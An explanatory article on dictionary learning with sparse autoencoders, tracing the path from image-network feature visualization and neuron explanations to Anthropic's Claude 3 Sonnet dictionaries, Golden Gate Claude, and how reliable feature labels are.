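# Feature browsers and Golden Gate Claude as public demonstrations of dictionary learning

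## What a feature is and how dictionary learning finds one

Golden Gate Claude was a chatbot that the AI company Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024. Researchers had fixed one internal quantity of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet at a high value, and the chatbot kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in its answers. In Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, a user asks how to spend $10, and the chatbot recommends driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

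Anthropic calls such a quantity a feature. Its researchers found this one, along with millions of others, using dictionary learning, a family of methods that describe a model's internal state as a sum of a few entries from a very long list. The same methods produce the entries in feature browsers, websites where anyone can search for an entry and open its page.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

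A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current language models, including Claude 3 Sonnet, are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, then runs the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, so the vector at "Bridge" can reflect the "Golden Gate" before it. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, small units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and apply a simple nonlinear function to the result.

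Each part adds its output to the vector it reads instead of overwriting it, so a single running vector at every position connects the first layer to the last. This vector is called the residual stream. A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, and the residual stream at one token and one depth is a list of them. Anything the later layers use from the earlier ones has to be somewhere in these lists, so they are a good place to look for what a model has computed about a text, but they are hard to interpret.

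### Why single numbers are hard to read

A single neuron often appears to stand for more than one thing, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model of their own, the researchers found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

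The individual numbers in the residual stream are even harder to interpret. If someone rotated every residual vector in the same way and adjusted the surrounding weights to undo the rotation, every coordinate would change but the model's outputs would stay the same. So there is no particular reason to expect the 500th number to mean anything, and any meaning should lie in combinations of numbers.

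Two hypotheses about these combinations underlie the work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed set of proportions among the numbers. How far the vector extends in that direction gives the strength of the concept, and the contributions of several concepts add up. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known finding that subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The paper also gives a reason to expect linear representations in general. Networks compute mostly with weighted sums, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction with one weighted sum.

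The superposition hypothesis adds that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Storing features this way causes interference, meaning that a measurement along one direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

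Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen, using very small networks that had to store five features of unequal importance in two numbers. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 percent of inputs, the network stored four, in two opposed pairs. At 90 percent it stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart and overlap by about 0.31. If two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, which rarely happens when each feature is rare, a measurement along either direction gives 1.31 instead of 1.

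A nonlinear step also helps, usually the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features stored in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers almost all of the variation in both, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of the variation in each unexplained.

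Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they may seem. Shi and colleagues note that features at right angles to each other also produce mixed neurons if their directions don't line up with the neurons. Bricken and colleagues give another example, a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each with a different correct next token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82, if the neuron fires only for the first feature, and ln 2, about 0.69, if it fires for the first two. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron for reasons unrelated to superposition.

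Researchers have disputed the observations about neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for Inception's mixed neurons. He also estimated that roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative values, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. By contrast, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons for each token, with the largest Gemma 3 model needing about twenty times as many as the smallest.

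All of this concerns neurons in the MLPs. If most of them are interpretable, they are a serious alternative to dictionary entries as units of study. But that would not make it easier to interpret the individual numbers in the residual stream, which is what the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries describe.

### The sparse autoencoder

If both hypotheses are roughly right, every activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long, unknown list. Dictionary learning tries to reconstruct that list from a large sample of vectors. Even if the list were known, working out which directions produced a given vector would mean solving for more unknowns than the vector has numbers. This is possible only because most of the unknowns are zero, and solving the problem exactly is computationally intractable. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods, then chose a cruder one, the sparse autoencoder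 (SAE), because it can train on billions of vectors. They also worried that a more powerful method might recover information that the model itself can't use, whereas an SAE is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

An SAE is a small two-layer network, separate from the language model. Training it does not change the language model's weights. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the paper behind Golden Gate Claude, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on residual stream vectors from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. They first rescaled the vectors so that their average squared length equaled *D*, the number of dimensions. Here, $\mathbf{x}$ is one rescaled vector and *F* is the number of dictionary entries, about 34 million in their largest dictionary.

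The first layer, the encoder, computes a strength for every entry:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

Here $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of entry *i*. $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ is a learned list of *D* weights that serves as a kind of template. The dot between it and $\mathbf{x}$ means multiplying the two number by number and adding up the products. The bias $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ is a learned constant. When it is negative, it acts as a threshold, because the ReLU sets the strength to zero unless $\mathbf{x}$ matches the template well enough.

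The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the vector from the strengths:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

$\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$ is the direction for entry *i*, also a list of *D* numbers, and $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$ is a constant vector that the decoder always adds. The result $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. The difference $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the model's state that the dictionary does not capture. It is never zero in practice, and in Claude 3 Sonnet it was substantial.

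Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average over } \mathbf{x} \text{ of } \Big( \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \big[\, \ell_1 f_1(\mathbf{x}) + \ell_2 f_2(\mathbf{x}) + \dots + \ell_F f_F(\mathbf{x}) \,\big] \Big)$$

The average runs over the training vectors, the double bars denote the length of a vector, and $\ell_i$ is the length of entry *i*'s decoder direction. The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second, known as an L1 penalty, adds λ for every unit of strength, weighted by $\ell_i$. Most strengths stay at zero because using an entry lowers the total only if it reduces the error term by more than it adds to the penalty. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5, a value that is meaningful only alongside their rescaling of the vectors. The penalty includes $\ell_i$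 because otherwise the SAE could halve all the strengths and double the lengths of all the directions, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

### A small invented example

This example uses activations with only two numbers and a dictionary of three directions, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−0.6, −0.8), each of length 1. The encoder uses the same directions as templates, with a bias of −0.5 for each. The decoder's constant is zero, and λ is 1. None of these numbers comes from a real model. The computation for the activation **x** = (3, 1) is as follows.

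| Direction | Match with **x** | After the bias | Strength after the ReLU | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | (2.5, 0) |
| B = (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| C = (−0.6, −0.8) | −2.6 | −3.1 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The reconstruction is (2.5, 0.5), which leaves an error of (0.5, 0.5). The error's squared length is 0.5 and the strengths add up to 3, so the loss is 3.5.

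Setting A to 3 and B to 1 would have given a perfect reconstruction but a higher loss, 4.0, because the extra strength adds more penalty than it removes in error. The L1 penalty generally makes strengths systematically too low, a side effect that Templeton and colleagues call shrinkage. There are also infinitely many other perfect reconstructions, since the dictionary has three directions and a plane needs only two. For example, A at 3.6, B at 1.8 and C at 1 also give (3, 1), with a loss of 6.4. All perfect reconstructions have zero error, so only the penalty distinguishes them, and it favors those with lower total strength.

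Direction C is needed for other inputs. For **x** = (−1.8, −2.4), the matches with A and B are negative, so the ReLU sets both to zero and only C is active, at 2.5. Three features fit into two dimensions here, as long as they rarely all occur together.

### Directions without names

Training produces a numbered list of directions and a rule for computing their strengths. The loss does not refer to words, topics or bridges. The entry behind Golden Gate Claude is 34M/31164353, which is number 31,164,353 in the dictionary of 34 million. Templeton and colleagues call the entries features. Some other authors prefer "latents", a term that avoids suggesting that each entry matches one of the model's own units. Elhage and colleagues had found such a unit hard to define. They considered three definitions and provisionally adopted one, which describes it as a property of the input to which a sufficiently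 large network would reliably devote a neuron.

A feature's name is therefore an interpretation added later. Researchers usually run a large sample of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is strongest, and look for what they have in common. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an illustrated introduction from Google, describes an automatic version in which a language model reads the passages and proposes a label. There is little alternative to automatic labeling when a dictionary has millions of entries.

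A label of this kind summarises when a feature is active, but not whether the rest of the model uses it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could in principle respond reliably to something and still have no function. To find out whether the model uses a feature, researchers have to intervene. Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output. Clamping is a form of steering that fixes one feature at a chosen value. Templeton and colleagues state this value as a multiple of the highest value they observed for that feature in the SAE's training data.

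## Pictures of neurons and the first feature browsers, 2015 to 2023

Feature browsers developed from tools that show what the parts of an image network respond to. Images were easier to work with than text because a program can change a pixel slightly, which it can't do with a word, and measure whether a neuron's activity rises or falls.

### Pictures made by optimisation

The best-known early pictures came from Google in June 2015. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) gave an ordinary photograph to an image classifier, chose a layer, changed the pixels to strengthen whatever that layer had detected, and repeated the process on the result. With each pass, a cloud that looked slightly like a bird looked more like one and activated the layer more strongly, until a detailed bird appeared. The finished pictures had hybrid animals in the sky and horizons lined with towers and pagodas.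 Animals were common because the network had learned mostly from pictures of animals. Two weeks later the three researchers released their code as *DeepDream*, which became the usual name for the technique.

Mordvintsev and colleagues also started from random noise and adjusted it until the network detected a particular object. The pictures for "dumbbell" had muscular arms attached. They guessed that the training images never showed a dumbbell without someone holding it, so the pictures could expose a mistake in what the network had learned.

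*Feature Visualization* (2017) applied this second method to single neurons and to channels, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in an image. The program calculates how each pixel affects the chosen neuron, adjusts all the pixels slightly to activate it more, and repeats. Without further constraints, this produces high-frequency noise that activates the neuron but shows nothing recognizable. Blurring the image between steps helps, as does shifting, rotating or rescaling it, because the noise patterns don't survive such changes. An appendix was already a simple browser, in which readers could click through the layers of the image network GoogLeNet, also called Inception v1, and look at every unit.

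A picture made this way shows one extreme case. For one neuron, the optimised image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers generated several different images for the neuron, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. Real photographs that activated the neuron supported this reading, and one showed a spoon with a fur-like texture. *Feature Visualization* pointed out that real photographs have an advantage here, since one can also look at those that activate a neuron only weakly.

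Both methods examine one unit or one image at a time. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues tried to map a whole layer instead. They collected activation vectors from many images, arranged them on a plane so that similar vectors lay close together, and divided the plane into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the vectors and used optimisation to make a picture of the average. Viewers could move from animal ears to plants, buildings or food. Each cell's size reflected the number of vectors in it, and its label gave the class that the average vector most supported.

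In 2020, OpenAI published *Microscope*, a reference collection of pictures covering every significant layer and neuron of eight image models. According to InfoQ (2020), users could see optimised images, dataset images that strongly activated a unit, and plots of the unit's responses to synthetic images. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, recommended it in *200 COP in MI* as "very fun to browse".

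### How far to trust the pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that optimised images can be completely unrelated to what a unit normally does. They added a small circuit to Inception v1, with a classifier that was 99.49 percent accurate at telling natural photographs from the artificial images that arise during optimisation. A unit in the circuit behaved as before on photographs but switched during optimisation to a behaviour the researchers had chosen, so the resulting picture could be anything, including the Mona Lisa. When they shuffled the pictures of the whole last layer, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. With a second method, they made all 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, produce nearly the same picture without changing its accuracy.

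These experiments concern someone who tampers with a network, for example to deceive an auditor. Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception v1. If a picture made for the "crocodile" output shows how the network recognises crocodiles, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of crocodiles do. But in about the first two thirds of the layers, activations on crocodile photographs were no more similar to those on the picture than to those on photographs of flowers or pizza. The similarity increased only in the last third.

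Geirhos and colleagues found another problem in three ResNet models, where 2 to 4 percent of units never activated on any of the training images. Pictures of channels made up entirely of these units still look as detailed as any others. This objection is more general because it also applies to other methods that look only at what activates a unit. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that researchers need other evidence to rely on the pictures, not that the pictures were useless.

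### From pictures to text

Nanda's website Neuroscope did for language models part of what Microscope had done for image models. Each neuron had a page showing the texts that activated it most, with the tokens shaded by activation strength. Using real texts avoided the problems of artificial images, although top examples can mislead in another way.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had described the problem in 2021 in Google's language model BERT. They collected the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly in several sets of text. The top sentences from one set often seemed to share a simple concept, but those from another set suggested a different one. They called this an interpretability illusion and also found it for combinations of neurons, so it could also affect dictionary features. They traced it partly to the geometry of BERT's internal space and partly to the texts, since any one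 collection covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. For instance, a neuron that responds to numbers in general could look like a price detector in financial news and a score detector in sports reports. They advised testing an interpretation on more than one dataset.

Reading example texts also takes a long time, and the language model GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI handed the task to GPT-4, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They published the explanations along with a website for viewing them. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

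1. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and picked the 20 on which a neuron was most active.
2. GPT-4 read these texts, with the neuron's strength at each token, and wrote a short explanation.
3. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's strength at each token of a text.
4. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if they are unrelated.

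More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions in activation space that GPT-4 could explain better. In one layer, the directions they found had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. Some of this improvement was inevitable because the search adjusted each direction to raise its score.

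High scores turned out to be weak evidence that an explanation was right. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested a sample of 300 from the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. The test sentences for each neuron contained either words that fitted the explanation or words that activated the neuron. On average, 64 percent of the fitting words activated the neuron, and 50 percent of the activating words fitted the explanation. The first figure measures the neuron's sensitivity to the concept and the second its specificity, which Huang and colleagues call precision and recall. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday.

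The scoring method can miss such errors because it uses so few texts. Huang and colleagues describe it as using ten, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. In their example, a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The error lowers the score only if "2001" occurs in the random texts. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is about 0.5 percent.

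Huang and colleagues also checked whether the model used the neurons as the explanations suggested. For example, if an explanation says that a neuron responds to years, one can give the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about a different year, and see whether the answer changes to match. They found no evidence that individual neurons had such effects. The explanations could still be right about when the neurons fire, because a model may spread a concept over many neurons, so that changing one does little.

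### A browser for dictionary features

Dictionary learning could find thousands of directions at once, without adjusting them to suit an explanation. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity* with a browser for the features it described. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, small enough that they could trace a feature's effect on the output almost directly. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on the MLP's activations and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features called A/1.

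The first feature the researchers examined in detail responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 98 percent when the feature is strongly active and 25 percent when it is barely active. The feature misses some Arabic tokens, including the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fires instead. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They also clamped it at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers from 1 to 10, to check that the new output fitted their interpretation. Golden Gate Claude later used the same technique on a much larger model. No single neuron did the same job as the feature, and the neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

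Bricken and colleagues acknowledged picking this feature, and three others they studied closely, for being easy to analyse. To judge typical features, one author rated a random sample of features and neurons on a 14-point scale without knowing which were which. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis. The test was limited because it relied on a single rater from the research team, though a language model also explained the features better than the neurons.

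A larger dictionary tended to divide features more finely. The smallest one had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The larger A/1 had three. One fired mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and one on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a pattern that puzzled the researchers at first. If features keep splitting like this, a dictionary may describe the model's concepts at one of several possible levels of detail rather than list them all.

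The dictionary was also incomplete. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with A/1's reconstruction, the model kept 79 percent of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. Of the 4,096 features, 168 were dead (they never fired on 100 million examples), and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. As a control, the researchers trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. It produced many features for single words, but the researchers could make little sense of the others. The original model's richer features therefore seem to reflect something it learned, not only patterns in the text.

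Readers could check much of this themselves in the browser, which covered every feature in the published dictionaries, including the uninterpretable ones. They could search the features or sort them at random to avoid relying on the researchers' selection. For each feature, they could see texts that activated it at different strengths and the effect of removing it on individual predictions. Another view showed all the features active on each token of a text. Nanda trained an SAE on a different one-layer model, then released two trained SAEs with a tutorial. Many of his features were interpretable too, but more than half belonged to a group that fired very rarely and shared almost the same encoder direction, which he couldn't interpret.

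### Reading a dashboard

Most feature browsers since then have used similar pages, called dashboards. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features from many models, has a typical one for 11-res-jb/1458, a feature of GPT-2 Small. In the name, "11" is the layer (counting from zero), "res" is the residual stream, "jb" is Joseph Bloom, who published the SAE, and "1458" is the feature's number among the SAE's 24,576 features.

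The page has two automatic labels for the feature. The older model GPT-3.5 Turbo produced "web browser names", while GPT-4o mini produced "technical terms and references related to web browsers and their features". Both used a version of OpenAI's method, which gives the model tokens paired with their activations. If the first label is right, the feature should fire on "Firefox" but not on "bookmarks" or "plugin", whereas the second label covers all three.

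Some dashboards also score each label, usually by how well a language model can use it to predict the feature's activity. The score depends heavily on the texts used. Bills and colleagues tested mainly whether a label separated a neuron's strongest activations from random text. Bricken and colleagues took half of their test examples from across the feature's whole range of strengths, which makes the test harder because the label must also predict weak activations.

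**Activation density** is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. Here it is 0.269 percent, or about one token in 370. The page's sample has 24,576 passages of web text, each 128 tokens long, so the feature would be active on about 8,500 of the roughly 3.1 million tokens. Names of web browsers are surely rarer than that in general web text, so the feature probably fires on other things too. That counts against the narrower label, at least as a complete description.

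**Promoted and suppressed tokens** are listed with estimates of how much the feature changes each token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into the probability that the token comes next. Feature 1458 most promotes " Firefox" (2.13), " IE" (2.08) and " browsers" (2.00), followed by others such as " Mozilla", " Chrome" and " Safari". Adding 2.13 to one token's logit alone would multiply its odds by about 8.4. The actual effect depends on how strong the feature is, and the estimates leave out anything the model's last layer does with the feature.

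The suppressed tokens include "ollah", " Lama" and " Boyle", with values of about −1 and no obvious theme. Bricken and colleagues found many such small, apparently meaningless effects in their model and attributed them to interference between features. The promoted tokens are better evidence that the feature has something to do with browsers. But they don't show which of the two labels is right, because they concern the next token rather than the one on which the feature fires. For example, a feature that fires on "plugin" could well promote "Firefox".

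**Top-activating examples** are usually the first thing people read, and often the main evidence for a feature's label. They show the feature at its strongest, where it also has the largest effect on the output, but they are a tiny part of its activity. Twenty examples would cover about 0.2 percent of the 8,500 tokens on which feature 1458 is active. Bricken and colleagues warned that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when judged only by their top examples, and that their other meanings appear at lower activation strengths.

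**Examples at lower strengths.** To avoid this, Bricken and colleagues divided the range between zero and a feature's maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled texts from each. Sampling at random from all active tokens would work less well, because weak activations are usually far more common than strong ones and few examples would come from the middle of the range. Examples at lower strengths can show other tokens that a feature fires on. Another GPT-2 Small feature on Neuronpedia fires on numbers such as 121, 180 and 270, in basketball scores and prices, at strengths between about 5.5 and 6. At 3.52 it fires on "oya" in the name of the newspaper "Novoya Gazeta", and at about 3 it fires on numbers again.

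One stray example could be noise, an error in the dictionary or part of a second meaning, and a reader would need more examples at that strength to tell which. Weak activations affect the output less, and most of the Arabic feature's total activation came from Arabic text despite the errors near zero. Even so, Bricken and colleagues thought some polysemanticity might remain in the weak activations.

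These examples can't fully test sensitivity, because the lists contain only texts on which the feature fired. Finding what it misses requires starting from the concept, as Huang and colleagues did. For feature 1458, that could mean trying sentences about browsers that don't name one, along with sentences that use browser names in other senses, such as a chrome bumper, a night at the opera or a safari in Kenya.

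## What the Claude 3 Sonnet paper measured, May 2024

The features in *Towards Monosemanticity* came from a one-layer model, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a model large enough to be useful. Templeton and colleagues tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Anthropic published their paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, on its website on 21 May 2024, eleven weeks after releasing the model, and posted it to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026.

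### Three dictionaries for one layer

The researchers trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. They chose the middle layer because they expected it to contain abstract features. The residual stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so training took less compute. They also suspected that large models often spread a single feature over several layers, and the residual stream combines the pieces from earlier layers, though not from later ones.

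The training data was text similar to what Claude 3 Sonnet was first trained on. It contained no images and none of the human-assistant conversations that Anthropic had used to turn the model into a chatbot.

The computation needed to train an SAE grows with the number of entries times the number of training steps. In smaller trial runs, the lowest achievable loss fell predictably as computation increased, and the researchers used this trend to choose the number of steps for their largest dictionary. The table shows how many entries were still in use at the end of training. An entry counts as dead if it was never active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

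| Dictionary | Entries | Dead | Live entries (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary therefore has eight times as many entries as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones. The training method used for *Towards Monosemanticity* had often left many dead features in large dictionaries. A month before the new paper, the April edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that an improved method left fewer than 1 percent of features dead, but the problem returned in the two larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead features. Some entries counted as dead may instead fire very rarely. A feature that fires on one token in 100 million has about a 90 percent chance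 of never firing in a sample of 10 million tokens.

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. In a dictionary with 12 million live features, that is about one in 40,000. The reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, leaving an error of up to 35 percent. Anthropic had also trained a dictionary with the same penalty on the residual stream of a four-layer model, where the error was about 16 percent with only 33 features active per token. These figures don't measure how much the missing part matters to the model, because its share of the variance can differ from its importance.

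### Do the features match their labels?

Templeton and colleagues first examined four features, which they labelled the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure, and popular tourist attractions. They chose features that were straightforward to interpret and warned that these were not representative. At this stage they aimed only to show that interpretable features exist in a model of this size.

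To measure specificity, the researchers collected about 1,000 activations of each feature and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well the feature's label fitted each text. Scores ran from 0, for a label irrelevant to the text, to 3, for one that cleanly identified the part where the feature was active. The researchers also checked some examples by hand. Scores were consistently high when a feature was strongly active. Nearly all the strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature occurred on references to the bridge itself.

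Scores fell as activations weakened. At lower strengths, the bridge feature also responded to other bridges and monuments, and the transit feature responded to mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. The researchers suggested that activation strength might represent the model's confidence, that the feature might cover a central concept and related ones, that the dictionary might have separated the features badly, or that the label might be slightly wrong.

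The weak activations are also by far the most common. In *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader pointed out that Claude 3 Opus had rated the bridge irrelevant to a typical text where the bridge feature is active. The reader roughly estimated from the graph that the label fits less than 10 percent of the feature's activations. Templeton and colleagues had already addressed this kind of objection by arguing that the strongest activations affect the model most.

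Both can be right, because one counts activations and the other weights them by strength. In an invented example where nine in ten activations are at 5 percent of the maximum and the tenth is at 60 percent, the strong ones make up a tenth of the activations but 57 percent of the total strength. Which measure matters depends on how the feature is used. If someone clamps the feature far above its maximum, the weak activations hardly matter. But if someone wants an alarm that goes off whenever a "code error" feature is active, most of the alarms could be false, and raising the threshold would make it miss some real errors.

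The researchers tested the code error feature, 1M/1013764, in a more demanding way, by writing inputs to rule out other explanations. It fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire when "rihgt" appeared in walking directions in English, so it was not a general typo feature. Because it also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs, the researchers concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code, though probably not all of them. When they clamped it to a high value, the model reported an error in correct code.

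"Scaling Monosemanticity" also reports tests of another feature, 1M/697189, on small programs that define a function called "bar". The feature fired on "bar" when the function added two numbers but not when it multiplied them. It also fired when "bar" only called another function that did the adding. A feature that just matched a list of words could not produce this pattern, since the name "bar" was the same each time. These tests are better evidence for a label than a list of top examples because each could easily have failed, but they take a person's time and there are millions of features.

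### How often a feature misses its concept

Templeton and colleagues wrote that sensitivity was harder to measure than specificity, partly because measuring it requires a fair sample of texts about the concept.

The researchers did make one basic check. They gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, with any English in parentheses removed. In every language they showed, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary. It also responded to a photograph of the bridge, although the SAE had not been trained on activations from images. Because some features fire on images of almost anything, the researchers first excluded every feature that was also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. The bridge feature then ranked first, followed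 by two features for places and phone numbers in San Francisco.

These results are good evidence that the feature responds to the bridge and not to an English phrase. They are weak evidence about its sensitivity, because an encyclopedia's opening sentence is about as clear a mention of the bridge as one could find. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggested a simple additional test, searching a large body of text for "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting how strongly the feature fires on each occurrence.

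Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024 reported a larger test. For each of the four showcase features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 passages of 128 tokens and rated the concept's relevance to each passage from 0 to 10. Among passages rated 9 or 10, the researchers counted a feature as responding if it was active on even one token. Too few passages were about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The other three did not respond to most of their highly rated passages.

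The brain sciences feature, for example, did not activate on a passage rated 10 about proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue. The tourist attractions feature did not activate on a passage about Angkor Wat. The examples in the original paper suggest one reason for the brain sciences miss. In most of that feature's top texts, people discuss books or ask what to study, while the missed passage reads like a journal abstract. The feature may represent something narrower than its label, such as casual discussion of the field.

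Other features often covered what the three showcase features missed, including one that tends to fire near the word "brain". Each showcase feature still ranked between the top 0.1 and 10 percent of its dictionary for responding to its concept. The most responsive features were not always better choices. The top one for brain sciences seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, whether or not they concerned the brain. But for tourist attractions, a feature for the history of such places, 1M/11480, fired in every passage rated 9 or higher. Anthropic concluded that several features may together represent a broad topic, but the researchers couldn't account for every clear instance of a concept, even by combining features.

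The usual label, "the brain sciences feature", is misleading. When the feature is strongly active, the text is very likely about brain science, but inactivity is only weak evidence that the text is about something else.

### Random features against random neurons

The four showcase features were hand-picked, so they can't show how interpretable a typical feature is. Templeton and colleagues therefore compared 100 random features with 100 random MLP neurons. Claude 3 Opus explained each unit and then used the explanation to predict further activations, much as GPT-4 had done for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Its predictions were significantly better for features on average. Random features also scored significantly higher on the 0 to 3 specificity scale than neurons from the layer just before the SAE. The researchers inspected 50 features and 50 neurons themselves and found that the neurons typically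 responded to several unrelated contexts.

Another reason to compare features with neurons was that the SAE might simply have rediscovered individual neurons, making it unnecessary, since the residual stream receives the outputs of all the earlier MLPs. For a random subset of the 1M features, the researchers calculated the correlation with every neuron in all earlier layers. For 82 percent of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, although *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* noted that a correlation of 0.3 is still far above chance. The researchers also compared some of the best matches by eye and found almost no resemblance in meaning.

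This is reasonable evidence that the SAE found something other than neurons, and that the average feature is easier to describe than the average neuron. It doesn't show whether features or neurons are better for tracing how a model reaches an answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features for this purpose. If so, an explanation built from neurons need not have more parts than one built from features, even if some of the parts are harder to name.

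### The browser and the map of neighbours

Anthropic published a feature browser with the paper. Clicking a feature's number opened a page of example texts, with the strongest activations first, then random samples from evenly spaced intervals of activation strength, as in the browser for *Towards Monosemanticity*. This layout doesn't show how common weak activations are, since an interval with most of the activations gets no more room than one with very few. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* proposed printing each interval's share of all activations beside it.

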